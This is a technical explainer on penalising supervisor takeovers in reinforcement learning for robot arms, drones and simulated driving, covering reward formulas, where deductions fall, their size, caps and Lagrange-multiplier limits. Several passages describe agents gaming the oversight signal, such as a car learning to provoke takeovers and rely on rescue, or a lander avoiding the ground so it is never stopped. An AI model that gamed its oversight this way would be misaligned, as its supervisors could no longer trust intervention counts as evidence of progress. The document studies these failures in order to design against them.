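# Penalising supervisor interventions in reinforcement learning

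## What an intervention penalty is and why it is used

An intervention penalty is a negative reward that a learning system receives when a supervisor has to stop it or take over from it. Engineers use these penalties in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. They use them mostly for robots, drones and driving, where somebody has to stand by anyway to prevent accidents. They hope the system will come to need the supervisor less.

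In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), for example, an operator with a hand controller watched an industrial robot arm learn to put a peg into a hole. When the arm's motion looked likely to end badly, for instance with a jammed peg, the operator took over, steered the arm back to a position from which it could recover, and gave back control. The training program then subtracted a little reward from each of the three moves the arm had made just before the takeover, with the largest deduction from the last.

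The *agent* is the system being trained, here the program that moves the arm. Seven times a second it receives the *state*, a description of the situation (camera images and readings of the arm's own position), and chooses an *action*, a small movement of the gripper. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The training program records a *reward* for each action, and in this experiment the reward for the task itself is 10 for success, −2 for a failed attempt and 0 for the moves in between. The *supervisor* here is the operator, but an expert policy or an automatic safety filter can also fill this role.

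The agent's objective is the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and set to 0.97 here, shrinks a reward by 3 per cent for every move that separates it from the present. A successful insertion twenty moves away, a little under three seconds, is therefore worth about 5.4 instead of 10. The agent keeps a running estimate of these discounted totals, its *value function*. For an action $a$ in a state $s$ at step $t$, the estimate is of

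$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen next. Training corrects the estimate against what did happen and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

The value function also passes a penalty back to earlier moves. If a tilted approach tends to end in a takeover a second later, its estimated value falls, even though the program subtracted nothing for that move. The agent can then learn to straighten its approach well before the point at which the operator would have taken over.

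### The general formula

Most versions of the idea fit one line. Let $r_t$ be the task reward at step $t$, and let $o_t$ be 1 at an intervention onset, the step at which control passes from agent to supervisor, and 0 at every other step. The agent then trains on

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\, o_t$$

where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, wrote the rule in essentially this form for a driving simulator. If a person seizes the wheel at step 40 and holds it until step 55, the agent pays once, at step 40. Wu and colleagues' reason for sparing the other steps is that the human is driving by then, so the states that follow are not evidence of anything the agent did wrong. Adding terms to a task reward in order to guide learning goes by the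 name of *reward shaping*, and the intervention penalty is one such term.

Some designers move the deduction to the steps before the onset, as in the peg example, and others penalise every step under the supervisor's control. Penalising each onset gives the agent a reason to cause fewer takeovers, while penalising each step gives it a reason to cause shorter ones as well. In the literature, "intervention rate" can mean either the number of interventions per episode or per mile, or the share of time under the supervisor's control, and one can rise while the other falls. Designers can also set $r_t$ to zero throughout, so that the penalty is the only reward.

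### What a takeover can supply

A takeover puts several kinds of information into the training record, and methods differ in which of them they use.

The most obvious is the supervisor's own behaviour. While the operator steers the peg back into line, the program can record each movement and train the agent to copy it using an *imitation loss*, a training term that pulls the agent's actions towards the supervisor's. Many methods do only this. The best known, DAgger, asks an expert what the right action would have been in the states the learner reached. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take control. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, object that the methods of this kind that let the expert step in do nothing to reduce the number of takeovers, and do not use the data from the stretches in which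 the agent acted on its own.

The timing of a takeover provides information beyond the supervisor's corrections. It shows that someone who understood the task judged the preceding moves bad enough to stop, which is useful even if the system ignores what the supervisor did next. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the field into learning from intervention actions and learning from intervention signals. Many systems do both. Iavorskaia and colleagues describe each takeover as giving "two complementary learning signals", and their robot arm learns from the operator's corrections as well as from the penalty. Systems can also use the timing without putting it in the reward. *UniIntervene++* (2026) cites a system called Sirius, which treats takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot and weights the recorded data accordingly.

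Designers also use a penalty to save the supervisor's limited effort. Li and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator to maximise an estimate of how well the driving matches human intentions, minus the expected total penalty for future takeovers. They added the penalty because the estimate described the joint behaviour of human and agent, so the human's good driving after a takeover made the agent's bad action before it look harmless. An agent trained on that estimate alone could learn to provoke takeovers, for example by heading off the road when it was already near the edge, and leave the human to correct the car. Another driving-simulator paper, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), adopts a similar small penalty and justifies it by the cognitive load on the human mentor.

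An intervention penalty uses the timing of the supervisor's interventions and the effort they take. It does not use the corrective actions, so many systems add an imitation loss to learn from them.

The formula subtracts λ for each intervention, whether the penalty is meant to measure bad behaviour or the supervisor's effort. The difference matters when a supervisor steps in needlessly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained drones to fly between obstacles and noticed that their simulated supervisor, a program standing in for a person, sometimes took control from a drone that would have cleared the obstacle by itself. Such a takeover is an accurate record of effort but wrong as evidence about the drone's flying, and the penalty steers the drone away from something harmless. A designer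 who has not decided which of the two the penalty is meant to measure will find it hard to say whether these cases are noise.

### Why designers use the signal

Intervention penalties are appealing partly because collecting the data takes almost no extra effort. A safety driver or drone operator has to be there anyway, and it is easy to log when control passes from one party to the other. In driving, the number of disengagements, or times a human takes back control, was already a common measure of progress before anyone trained on them.

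Intervention penalties are also used because good supervision removes failures from the training data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns that collisions are bad by colliding, often thousands of times, but a supervisor who does the job properly prevents those collisions. Wang and colleagues' drones trained on data that contained no crashes, because the simulated supervisor prevented about 95 per cent of collisions and the researchers discarded the episodes with the rest. Without crashes in the data, the supervisor's takeovers mark the places where a crash was coming. If those takeovers carried no penalty, the training data would show little going wrong, even for an agent that the supervisor kept rescuing.

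Designers also like to avoid writing reward functions by hand, and a supervisor can recognise bad driving without being able to state a formula for it. Reward functions are hard to write, though Goecks (2020) overstates this a little in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* by saying that explicit ones do not exist in real robotic applications. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a reward that would lead a car to overtake, yield, make emergency stops and negotiate with other drivers. Even a modest task needs tuning. The drone's task reward used hand-picked coefficients to reward speed towards the goal and penalise speed in general, balanced so that the best score came at 0.2 metres per second.

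*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made the argument that did most to establish the penalty as a method in its own right, which is that supervisors are usually better at detecting mistakes than at correcting them. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, whereas an agent penalised for needing the driver can learn to avoid the situation, and may end up driving better than its supervisor.

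Some direct evidence supports this distrust of supervisors' corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, who each supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks while it trained. They tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled, which is when a warning signal should come. But judged by a reference value function, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. An imitation loss would also copy the remaining corrections, which were no improvement on what the robot was about to do.

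The penalty relies instead on an assumption that Luo and colleagues state: supervisors need not act well, but the timing of their interventions must correlate with how badly the agent is doing. Zhang and colleagues tested how consistent that timing is. They took 100 videos of a robot policy failing at various tasks and had two operators watch each video five times, marking the point at which they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, a third of a second, and for the less consistent operator 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. In the peg experiment the three penalised moves span less than half a second, so an operator whose timing varies by several seconds will sometimes penalise moves unrelated to the mistake. The result shows that a takeover is a noisy label, although these operators were watching recordings and people at the controls may be more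 or less consistent.

### From Atari games to robot arms

The modern line of work begins with *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which a human watched an agent play Atari video games and blocked the actions that the researchers had declared catastrophic. Each time the human blocked an action, the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward, to discourage it from trying again. A year later, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to drones, first simulated and then real, and made reducing takeovers an explicit goal of training.

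Later work used driving simulators. Wu and colleagues kept a conventional task reward and added the penalty at the start of an intervention. Li and colleagues dropped the environment's reward and relied on human takeovers, with a penalty for each. Luo and colleagues used the simplest scheme of the three. Their agent receives −1 for the step before a takeover and zero for every other step, with no task reward or imitation loss. They tested it in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

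By 2026 most of the new work concerns robot manipulation, and much of it is meant to fix weaknesses of the plain penalty. Zhang and colleagues model the variation in when humans intervene instead of treating each takeover as a precise label. Iavorskaia and colleagues apply the penalty to an agent that learns only small corrections to a policy copied from demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, while the human remains as a safety backstop.

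### When does a falling count mean that the agent has improved?

Nearly all of these projects report that interventions went down. The penalty trains the agent to avoid interventions, so the drop shows that training worked in that narrow sense, but not whether the agent got better at the task. In the version Luo and colleagues use, the highest possible total reward is zero, and every policy that never provokes a takeover reaches it, including policies that accomplish nothing.

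Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give a clear example in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. A simulated spacecraft has to land, and the supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and it learned to do the latter when avoiding interventions was its only objective. This happened because the supervisor's rule has low *informativeness*, the paper's term for how far the absence of interventions narrows behaviour down to doing the task well.

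A low intervention count can also depend on the supervisor still being there. When Wang and colleagues trained their simulated drone on the penalty without an imitation loss, its intervention rate, measured as a share of time, looked acceptable while the supervisor was there to help. Without the supervisor, the drone collided in 42 per cent of tests, because it had learned to avoid trouble most of the time but had learned nothing about how to respond when trouble occurred.

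Interventions may also become less frequent because the supervisor is catching fewer errors. Li and colleagues warn that frequent demands exhaust a human supervisor and lead to late or mistaken feedback. If a tired operator misses half of the agent's errors, interventions fall by as much as they would if the agent made half as many.

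## How the penalty is placed, sized and limited

The formula $r_t - \lambda o_t$ leaves the designer to decide which recorded step carries the deduction, how large λ should be, and what happens when an agent needs rescuing repeatedly in one episode. Published methods differ widely. Of two that both give a reward of 10 for success, one deducts 10 for a takeover and the other deducts about 0.1.

### Which step carries the deduction

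These programs keep a store of past steps and train on it repeatedly. In the usual arrangement each record holds a state, the action the machine executed, the reward, and the state that came next. From such a record the program moves its value function towards

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action the current policy would choose in state $s$. A deduction from $r_t$ lowers the estimate for whichever action shares its record, so moving it by a single step can shift it from the agent's action to the supervisor's.

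Take again the person who seizes the steering wheel at step 40. In the method of Wu and colleagues, which they call PHIL, the deduction belongs to step 40, the first step under human control. The program stores the action the car executed, which at step 40 is the human's, and keeps no record of what the agent was about to do. With PHIL's penalty of 10, the updates for steps 40 and 39 are

$$Q(s_{40}, a^{\text{human}}_{40}) \leftarrow r_{40} - 10 + \gamma\,Q(s_{41},\pi(s_{41}))$$

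$$Q(s_{39}, a_{39}) \leftarrow r_{39} + \gamma\,Q(s_{40},\pi(s_{40}))$$

The update for step 40 lowers the estimate for the human's correction, which was presumably the right action. The update for step 39 concerns the agent's own last move and does not include the deduction. The deduction can affect that update only through $Q(s_{40},\pi(s_{40}))$, the estimate for what the agent would have done at step 40 if left alone, and the store has no record of how that would have turned out. A neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar inputs, so some of the reduction will spread from the human's action to the agent's. The imitation loss also helps by pulling the policy towards the human's action at step 40. As $\pi(s_{40})$ comes to resemble that action, its estimate falls too, and the moves that led to the takeover lose value, as the designer intended. PHIL uses a discount factor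 of 0.95 and ten steps per second, so a move made one second before the onset would then lose about 6, and a move made two seconds before it about 3.6.

Wu and colleagues describe the deduction as a penalty for reaching a state where a person had to step in, which the car should have avoided. On that reading, it hardly matters whose action is recorded. But their value function rates actions in states, so the deduction lowers the estimate for the human's action. PHIL avoids most of the harm by how it trains the policy. On steps that the agent drove, the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates. On steps that the human drove, it only copies the human, so the low estimate for the correction does not directly counteract the copying.

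It does have a side effect on which records the program uses. PHIL replays some records more often than others, and for human-driven steps the priority includes the term

$$\exp\left(Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) - Q(s,\pi(s))\right)$$

so that corrections much better than the agent's own choice come up more often. If the deduction lowered the human's estimate by 10 and left the agent's where it was, this term would shrink by a factor of about 22,000 at exactly the step where the correction began. The real effect must be smaller, because the agent's estimate falls too and because the priority also grows with the size of the prediction error, which a fresh deduction increases. Still, the penalty and the replay scheme are pulling against each other at that step.

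Zhang and colleagues, in GAINS, move the deduction back by one step. Their rule, leaving aside penalties for other things, is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - o_{t+1}$$

The record of step 39 holds both the agent's own action and the penalty of 1, so the estimate for that action falls at the first update. GAINS has no imitation loss that could have carried the penalty back.

This placement makes a stronger assumption, that the last move before the takeover was at fault. That is doubtful because human supervisors take time to react. If the real mistake happened at step 30 and reliably led to the takeover, the misplaced penalty does limited damage, because the value function passes it back and, at GAINS's discount factor of 0.97, about three-quarters of it reaches step 30. But the move at step 39 still receives the full penalty, though it wasn't at fault, so the agent will waste attempts on other actions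 in that position that also end in a takeover.

Iavorskaia and colleagues spread the deduction over several of the agent's moves instead. In the notation used here their rule, before any cap, is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\left(o_{t+1} + \rho\, o_{t+2} + \dots + \rho^{I-1} o_{t+I}\right)$$

where $I$ is the number of moves that share the deduction and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks it with each move further from the takeover. They set λ to 0.05, ρ to 0.6 and $I$ to 3. The final move before the takeover loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018. The reason for the decay is that the further back a move lies, the less certain anyone can be that it contributed. The program can only apply these deductions after the event, since nothing at step 37 shows that a takeover will come at step 40.

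The value function partly reverses this gradation, because the estimate for each move also includes the discounted deductions that come after it. If a takeover is certain to follow, the final move carries only its own deduction of 0.05, the move before it carries 0.03 plus 0.97 times 0.05, or 0.079, and the earliest of the three carries 0.094. An agent with a safe alternative therefore gains almost twice as much by switching to it at the earliest move as at the last. The scheme favours early correction, although the decay in the formula, which puts the largest single deduction on the final move, suggests the opposite. That seems a sensible incentive for a peg that is beginning to tilt.

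### How large the deduction is

The full penalty for one takeover in Iavorskaia and colleagues' robot experiments is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.018 = 0.098. The program applies it only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so takeovers can reduce an episode's reward by at most 0.196. That is about 2 per cent of the reward for success and a tenth of the penalty for a failed attempt.

The penalties are also small compared with the effect of discounting. A success on the present move is worth 10 and a success one move later is worth 9.7, so near the end of the task a delay of one move, a seventh of a second, loses 0.3, which is more than the whole episode's penalties. An agent that gave up on the peg to avoid takeovers would forgo a reward of 10 and lose 2 for the failure, while avoiding at most 0.196 in penalties. The designers chose λ so that the penalty would discourage moves that lead to takeovers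 "without overwhelming the sparse success signal".

The robot learned noticeably more slowly when the researchers removed this small penalty. A likely reason is that the agent chooses between actions in the same state by comparing their estimated values, so even a small difference can affect its choice. Early in training the agent rarely succeeds by itself, and the estimates for a slightly tilted and a slightly straighter approach may be almost equal. The deduction of 0.05 also applies immediately to particular moves, whereas the reward of 10 has to propagate back through dozens of them.

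Like the peg experiments, GAINS gives 10 for success and discounts by a factor of 0.97 per move, so the penalties can be compared directly. GAINS deducts 1, about ten times as much as the peg experiments. With discounting, a success 76 or more moves away is worth less than a single penalty incurred now. Three of the four simulated tasks in GAINS have episodes of 50 to 70 moves, too short for that to happen. The fourth, in which the robot pushes boxes into position, allows 200 moves, so near the start of an episode a success may be worth less to the agent than avoiding one takeover. In the peg experiments, a success would have to be about 152 moves away, or nearly 22 seconds, to be worth less than one penalty, and successful attempts took less than nine seconds on average in every task.

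The intervention penalty should also be compared with the other rewards. On its physical robots, GAINS deducts 0.05 for every move that passes without success and 1 for a takeover, so one takeover is penalised as much as twenty moves of delay. Breaking a safety rule, such as leaving the permitted workspace, also loses the agent 1, the same as being stopped in time. In simulation, a violation ends the episode as well, and with it any chance of the success reward, so the agent still has a reason to prefer being stopped.

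PHIL's penalty looks like the harshest of these, but in one of its two driving tasks it is small compared with what the car loses by waiting. Wu and colleagues set the penalty at 10, equal to both the collision penalty and the reward for completing the manoeuvre. In that task, a left turn into traffic without signals, the program also deducts the difference, in metres per second, between the car's speed and a target of 5 at every step. A stationary car therefore loses 5 every tenth of a second, and after two-tenths of a second it has lost as much as it would from an intervention. If it waited indefinitely to avoid a takeover, its discounted loss would approach 100. A designer who copied the 10 to another task without the speed term would create a very different incentive.

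In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty larger than an episode's return, the total reward the agent collects from start to finish, so that no score could make up for a catastrophe. But many programs that learn Atari games use reward clipping, which limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings work for games with very different scoring. Clipping reduces a penalty of 1,000 or 10,000 to 1, so an agent still gains overall if attempting a forbidden action earns it two points. To prevent this, the designer has to subtract the penalty after clipping, or scale all the rewards down by the same factor to preserve their proportions.

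Zhang and colleagues dealt with a milder form of the same difficulty. Their program corrects each estimate according to its gap from a target, but the loss function limits how strong the correction can be when the gap is large. The limit is usually 1, so an unexpected success that leaves a gap of 10 produces no stronger a correction than an unexpected takeover that leaves a gap of 1, and the intended ten-to-one ratio is lost while the estimates are far off. They raised the limit to 10 to match the success reward. When they restored the limit of 1 in simulation, the robot became cautious, breaking fewer safety rules but completing the task less often.

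GAINS also strengthens the penalty through how it chooses actions during training, so the agent avoids takeovers more strongly than a deduction of 1 would suggest. Its value function estimates the full range of possible future rewards as well as their average. Before each move, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the best average over its worst outcomes (the worst half or the worst 70 per cent, depending on the task). Suppose one action leads equally often to a total reward of 8 or, after several takeovers, 2, while another always leads to 4.5. The first has the higher overall average, 5, but its worst half averages only 2, so the program takes the second.

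### Limiting the total

Early in training, an agent may need help many times in one episode, and the deductions add up. Iavorskaia and colleagues limit the total by penalising only the first $K$ takeovers of an episode, with $K$ set to 2. At their settings the limit seems to be mainly a precaution, because without it an agent would have to trigger about twenty takeovers in one episode before the deductions matched the penalty for failure, and about a hundred before they matched the reward for success.

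The rule also has a drawback, because it does not penalise any takeover after the second in an episode. The robot observes camera images and its own position but not the number of takeovers so far, so the same mistake in the same position is penalised on some occasions and not on others. The value function learns an average of the two. The average penalty is close to zero for positions that the robot usually reaches late in a difficult attempt, after two takeovers. In a long task, those may be the positions where it most needs correcting. A designer could avoid this by reducing the penalty with each successive takeover instead of removing it after a fixed number, although the robot would still be unable to observe how many takeovers had occurred.

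Zhang and colleagues limit how many takeovers the operator can start in each episode of their simulated tasks. The limit is 5 when the robot picks up a cube or opens a cabinet, 10 when it straightens a rope and 15 when it arranges boxes. They set these limits to keep comparisons between methods fair, but the limits also bound the total penalty. The bound is loose, because 15 takeovers incur a penalty of 15 before discounting, which is more than the reward for success. Once the operator reaches the limit, the robot's later mistakes go uncorrected and produce no penalty. PHIL has no limit, and two takeovers in an episode incur a penalty twice the size of its success reward.

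### The penalty as the only reward

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues dropped the task reward altogether, which leaves

$$r_t = -\,o_{t+1}$$

The value function is then the negative of a discounted count of takeovers, and the agent minimises only that count. If the agent's present move is the last before a takeover, its value is −1 plus the discounted penalties for later takeovers. If the next penalised move is $n$ steps ahead, the value is $-\gamma^n$ plus the later terms. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a delay of twenty steps, $-\gamma^n$ is about −0.54.

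When the penalty is the only reward, its size doesn't matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a penalty of 100 favours the same behaviour as a penalty of 1. The exception is an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, because the size of the penalty then matters relative to that bonus. Otherwise, the designer doesn't have to weigh the penalty against other rewards. But an agent that accomplishes nothing can still earn the top score, so it can learn what the designer wants only through the supervisor's decisions about when to step in.

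When Zhang and colleagues compared their method with RLIF, they gave RLIF the same success reward and safety penalties as their own method. They also ran the original version of RLIF on one simulated task, opening a cabinet. It kept pace for about 3,000 training steps and then deteriorated, which they attributed to the lack of any guidance towards the goal.

### Grading the penalty by disagreement

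All the deductions so far are the same for every takeover. Li and colleagues, whose driving method goes by the name HACO, vary the amount according to how much the agent and the human disagreed:

$$C(s,a_{\text{agent}}) = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{agent}}\cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{agent}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions, which measures how closely their directions match. The cost $C$ ranges from 0, when the actions point the same way, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. For example, an action might be a pair of numbers, the first for steering and the second for the pedals, with braking negative. If the agent accelerates straight ahead, (0, 1), and the human brakes, (0, −1), the cost is 2. If both accelerate but the agent steers right, (0.6, 0.8), and the human steers left, (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.28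 and the cost is 0.72.

Like PHIL, HACO penalises only the first step of a takeover. For that step, however, HACO stores both the agent's proposed action and the human's replacement, and attaches the penalty to the agent's action. This removes the problem with PHIL's records, because the penalty worsens the estimate for the rejected action and leaves the value of the human's correction unchanged.

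Li and colleagues introduced the grading because people react late. For example, an agent might drift towards a traffic cone at step 35 and begin to steer away by itself at step 40, just as the human grabs the wheel and steers the same way. A constant penalty would punish the agent's correct recovery, but the graded penalty would be close to zero because the two actions agree. In their only test with a constant penalty of 1, the agent ended up never leaving its starting point.

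But with a cost near zero at step 40, the value function has nothing to pass back to step 35, so the original mistake, the drift towards the cone, goes unpenalised too. The cosine also ignores how strong the actions are. If the agent touches the brake and the human stamps on it, the actions are (0, −0.1) and (0, −1). They point the same way, so the cost is zero, even though the difference may decide whether the car hits something. In a task with only one control, the cost is always 0 or 2, because two single numbers either share a sign or do not. PHIL's tasks are of this kind, with the agent working either the pedals or the wheel.

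HACO does not subtract the cost from a reward. It keeps a separate value function for it,

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

and trains the policy to make $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$ as large as possible, together with a bonus for varied actions. With an ordinary task reward this separation would be mostly a matter of bookkeeping. For any fixed policy, the value of $r - \lambda o$ equals the value of $r$ minus λ times the value of $o$, whether the program adds them up together or apart. Keeping them apart does let a designer see how many takeovers the agent expects, and change λ in the middle of training without rewriting the stored rewards.

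HACO has no task reward, though, and its $Q$ comes from the takeovers as well. On every step of a takeover, including those after the onset, training raises the estimate for the human's action and lowers the estimate for the action the agent would have taken. The resulting $Q$ ranks actions but has no natural unit. HACO subtracts $Q^{\text{int}}$ at full weight, but one cannot convert that weight into a number of takeovers per successful trip, as one can with the peg.

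*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same graded penalty, applied at the same point and with its own value function. It adds an adjustable weight, β, so that the policy maximises an objective containing $-\beta\,Q^{\text{int}}$, and a higher β gives an agent that relies less on the human. It also adds a penalty unrelated to the supervisor, which penalises the agent for disturbing the cars behind it, using a traffic model to predict how its driving will affect their speed. Each of these terms has its own weight, so the designer has more to tune. Depending on the weights, the agent can also reduce its total penalty by accepting an occasional takeover in exchange for smoother traffic, or the reverse.

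### A fixed price or a limit

Every method so far puts a price on takeovers and leaves the agent to settle how many to have. The designer can also fix the number and let the price adjust. Peng, Li and colleagues did this in 2021 with Expert-Guided Policy Optimization, or EGPO, which HACO's designers built before HACO. The supervisor in EGPO is a previously trained driving policy. At each step it checks how likely it would have been to choose the agent's action itself, lets the action through if that probability is above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes its own. Let $c_t$ be 1 on the steps where it substitutes and 0 elsewhere. Written in the standard form for such problems, the task is to find the policy that maximises

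$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right) \le C$$

where $C$ is the limit on interventions. The usual way to solve it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price λ that the program adjusts as it trains:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - C\bigr)$$

For any given λ, the agent faces the same trade-off as under a fixed penalty of λ for each intervened step. The difference lies in what happens to λ afterwards. After each round of training the program replaces it with

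$$\lambda + \eta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - C\bigr)$$

or with zero if that comes out negative, where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 2, the agent is running at 5, and η is 0.1. The penalty then rises by 0.3 in every round until interventions drop. If they drop to 1, it falls by 0.1 in every round and may reach zero.

A limit is easier to choose than a penalty when the designer knows how much help is available. Supervisors can understand "at most two interventions per trip" more readily than "0.098 per intervention". A fixed penalty can also be excessive early in training, when takeovers are frequent, and trivial later, whereas the multiplier λ adjusts to the agent's progress. However, the designer gives up control over what the agent sacrifices to stay under the limit. If the task cannot be done with two interventions, λ keeps rising until avoiding them outweighs the task reward. With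 a limit of zero, λ rises after every intervention and never falls. An agent comfortably under its limit soon has no incentive to reduce interventions further. And if the count falls only because a tired supervisor is missing mistakes, the program lowers the penalty on the mistakes that the supervisor still catches.

Li and colleagues report related evidence from the standard algorithms they compared with HACO. Two algorithms each learned to drive in simulation, once with a fixed deduction for collisions and once with a limit and a multiplier. The limit reduced collisions during training by about a third for one algorithm and about half for the other, but average success rates in testing also fell, from 82 to 73 per cent and from 69 to 51 per cent respectively. The results varied considerably between runs, and a collision, unlike a takeover, doesn't require anyone's decision. Still, the results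 fit the idea that a multiplier reduces the behaviour it penalises but makes the agent worse at its task.

The two approaches are easy to confuse, partly because of how papers label them. Li and colleagues write that HACO uses a "constrained optimization technique" to stop the agent from exploiting the human. But HACO's objective contains only a penalty with a constant weight, with no limit or adjustable multiplier, so this report classes it as a fixed penalty.

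### The designs side by side

In the table, "size" means the deduction for one takeover unless otherwise noted, and "cap" means any limit on the total deduction over an episode.

| Method | Placement | Size | Decay | Cap | Other learning signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | The agent's blocked action | More than an episode's whole return | None | None | Game score |
| Wu and colleagues (PHIL) | First step under human control, stored with the human's action | 10, against 10 for success and −10 for a collision | None | None | Task reward; imitation loss; priority replay of good corrections |
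| Zhang and colleagues (GAINS) | The agent's last step before onset | 1, against 10 for success | None | In simulation, the operator may start only 5 to 15 takeovers per episode | Task reward; penalty for safety violations |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues (Res-HIL) | The agent's last three steps before onset | 0.098 in all, against 10 for success and −2 for failure | Factor of 0.6 per step back | First two takeovers per episode; at most 0.196 | Task reward; imitation loss; small cost for large corrections to the base policy |
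| Luo and colleagues (RLIF) | The agent's last step before onset | 1, though the scale is immaterial | None | None | None |
| Li and colleagues (HACO) | Onset step, attached to the agent's rejected action | 0 to 2, by disagreement with the human | None | None | Values inferred from the human's corrections; bonus for varied actions |
| Huang and colleagues (HAIM-DRL) | Onset step, attached to the agent's rejected action | 0 to 2, times an adjustable weight | None | None | As in HACO, plus a cost for disturbing traffic |
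| Peng and colleagues (EGPO) | Every step on which the expert overrides the agent | Adjusts during training | None | Limit on the expected number of overridden steps | Task reward; the expert's actions |

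## What the penalty makes an agent prefer

If nothing penalises takeovers, an agent can learn to depend on rescue, which HACO's penalty was meant to prevent. Suppose a car receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination, and a supervisor steers it back onto the road whenever it heads for a wall. The car gets 10 whether it drives properly all the way or is rescued, so the task reward gives it no reason to drive well.

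The tie comes from how the program assigns credit. When the supervisor replaces the agent's action $a$ in state $s$ with another action, $a^{\text{sup}}$, everything afterwards results from $a^{\text{sup}}$. If the program credits the agent's choice with the outcome, then

$$Q(s,a) = Q(s,a^{\text{sup}})$$

for every action that the supervisor would override. A slight drift towards the wall and a sharp turn into it get the same estimate, which is the estimate for the supervisor's correction.

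The problem is worse when the supervisor drives better than the agent. Suppose the agent completes 80 per cent of trips alone, and 95 per cent when it heads for the wall and the supervisor takes over for the difficult stretch. If a completed trip earns 10, the average task reward is 8 for driving alone and 9.5 for heading at the wall, so training pushes the agent towards the wall. A penalty of λ per takeover reduces the 9.5 to 9.5 − λ, so driving alone is better only if λ is above 1.5. In general, the penalty has to exceed the extra task reward that a takeover brings.

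That threshold falls as the agent improves. A penalty of 0.1 against a success reward of 10, about the proportion in the peg experiments, is enough only once the agent's success rate alone is within one percentage point of its rate with help. Discounting adds to the penalty's effect if the rescue takes time, because the rescue delays the reward.

### Added rewards that cancel and penalties that add up

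A penalty that is large enough to discourage dependence may also make the agent worse at the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 which added rewards avoid this risk, and Wu and colleagues restate the result to defend PHIL's penalty. The designer picks a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds to the reward at each step

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

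This is *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

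Intervention penalties do not cancel in this way. Their discounted total is

$$-\lambda\sum_t \gamma^t o_t$$

which grows with every takeover. Two policies with different numbers of takeovers lose different amounts, and the one that was better at the task can end up behind.

In a particular task, an added reward can be harmless even if it isn't potential-based. An intervention penalty, for example, is harmless whenever some policy that is best at the task never triggers an intervention. Wu and colleagues describe potential-based shaping as the only form that preserves the optimal policy, which is true for a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the task.

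The proof is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted task reward of a policy π and $N(\pi)$ its expected discounted number of interventions, both with the supervisor present. Training with the penalty maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda N(\pi)$. Suppose $\pi^*$ has the highest possible $J$, and $N(\pi^*) = 0$. Since $N$ is never negative, every other policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) - \lambda N(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) \;=\; J(\pi^*) - \lambda N(\pi^*)$$

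so $\pi^*$ remains optimal, however large λ is. A policy can only tie with it by matching its task reward and also having no interventions. The penalty therefore removes the car that relies on rescue from the list of optimal policies and keeps the car that drives well.

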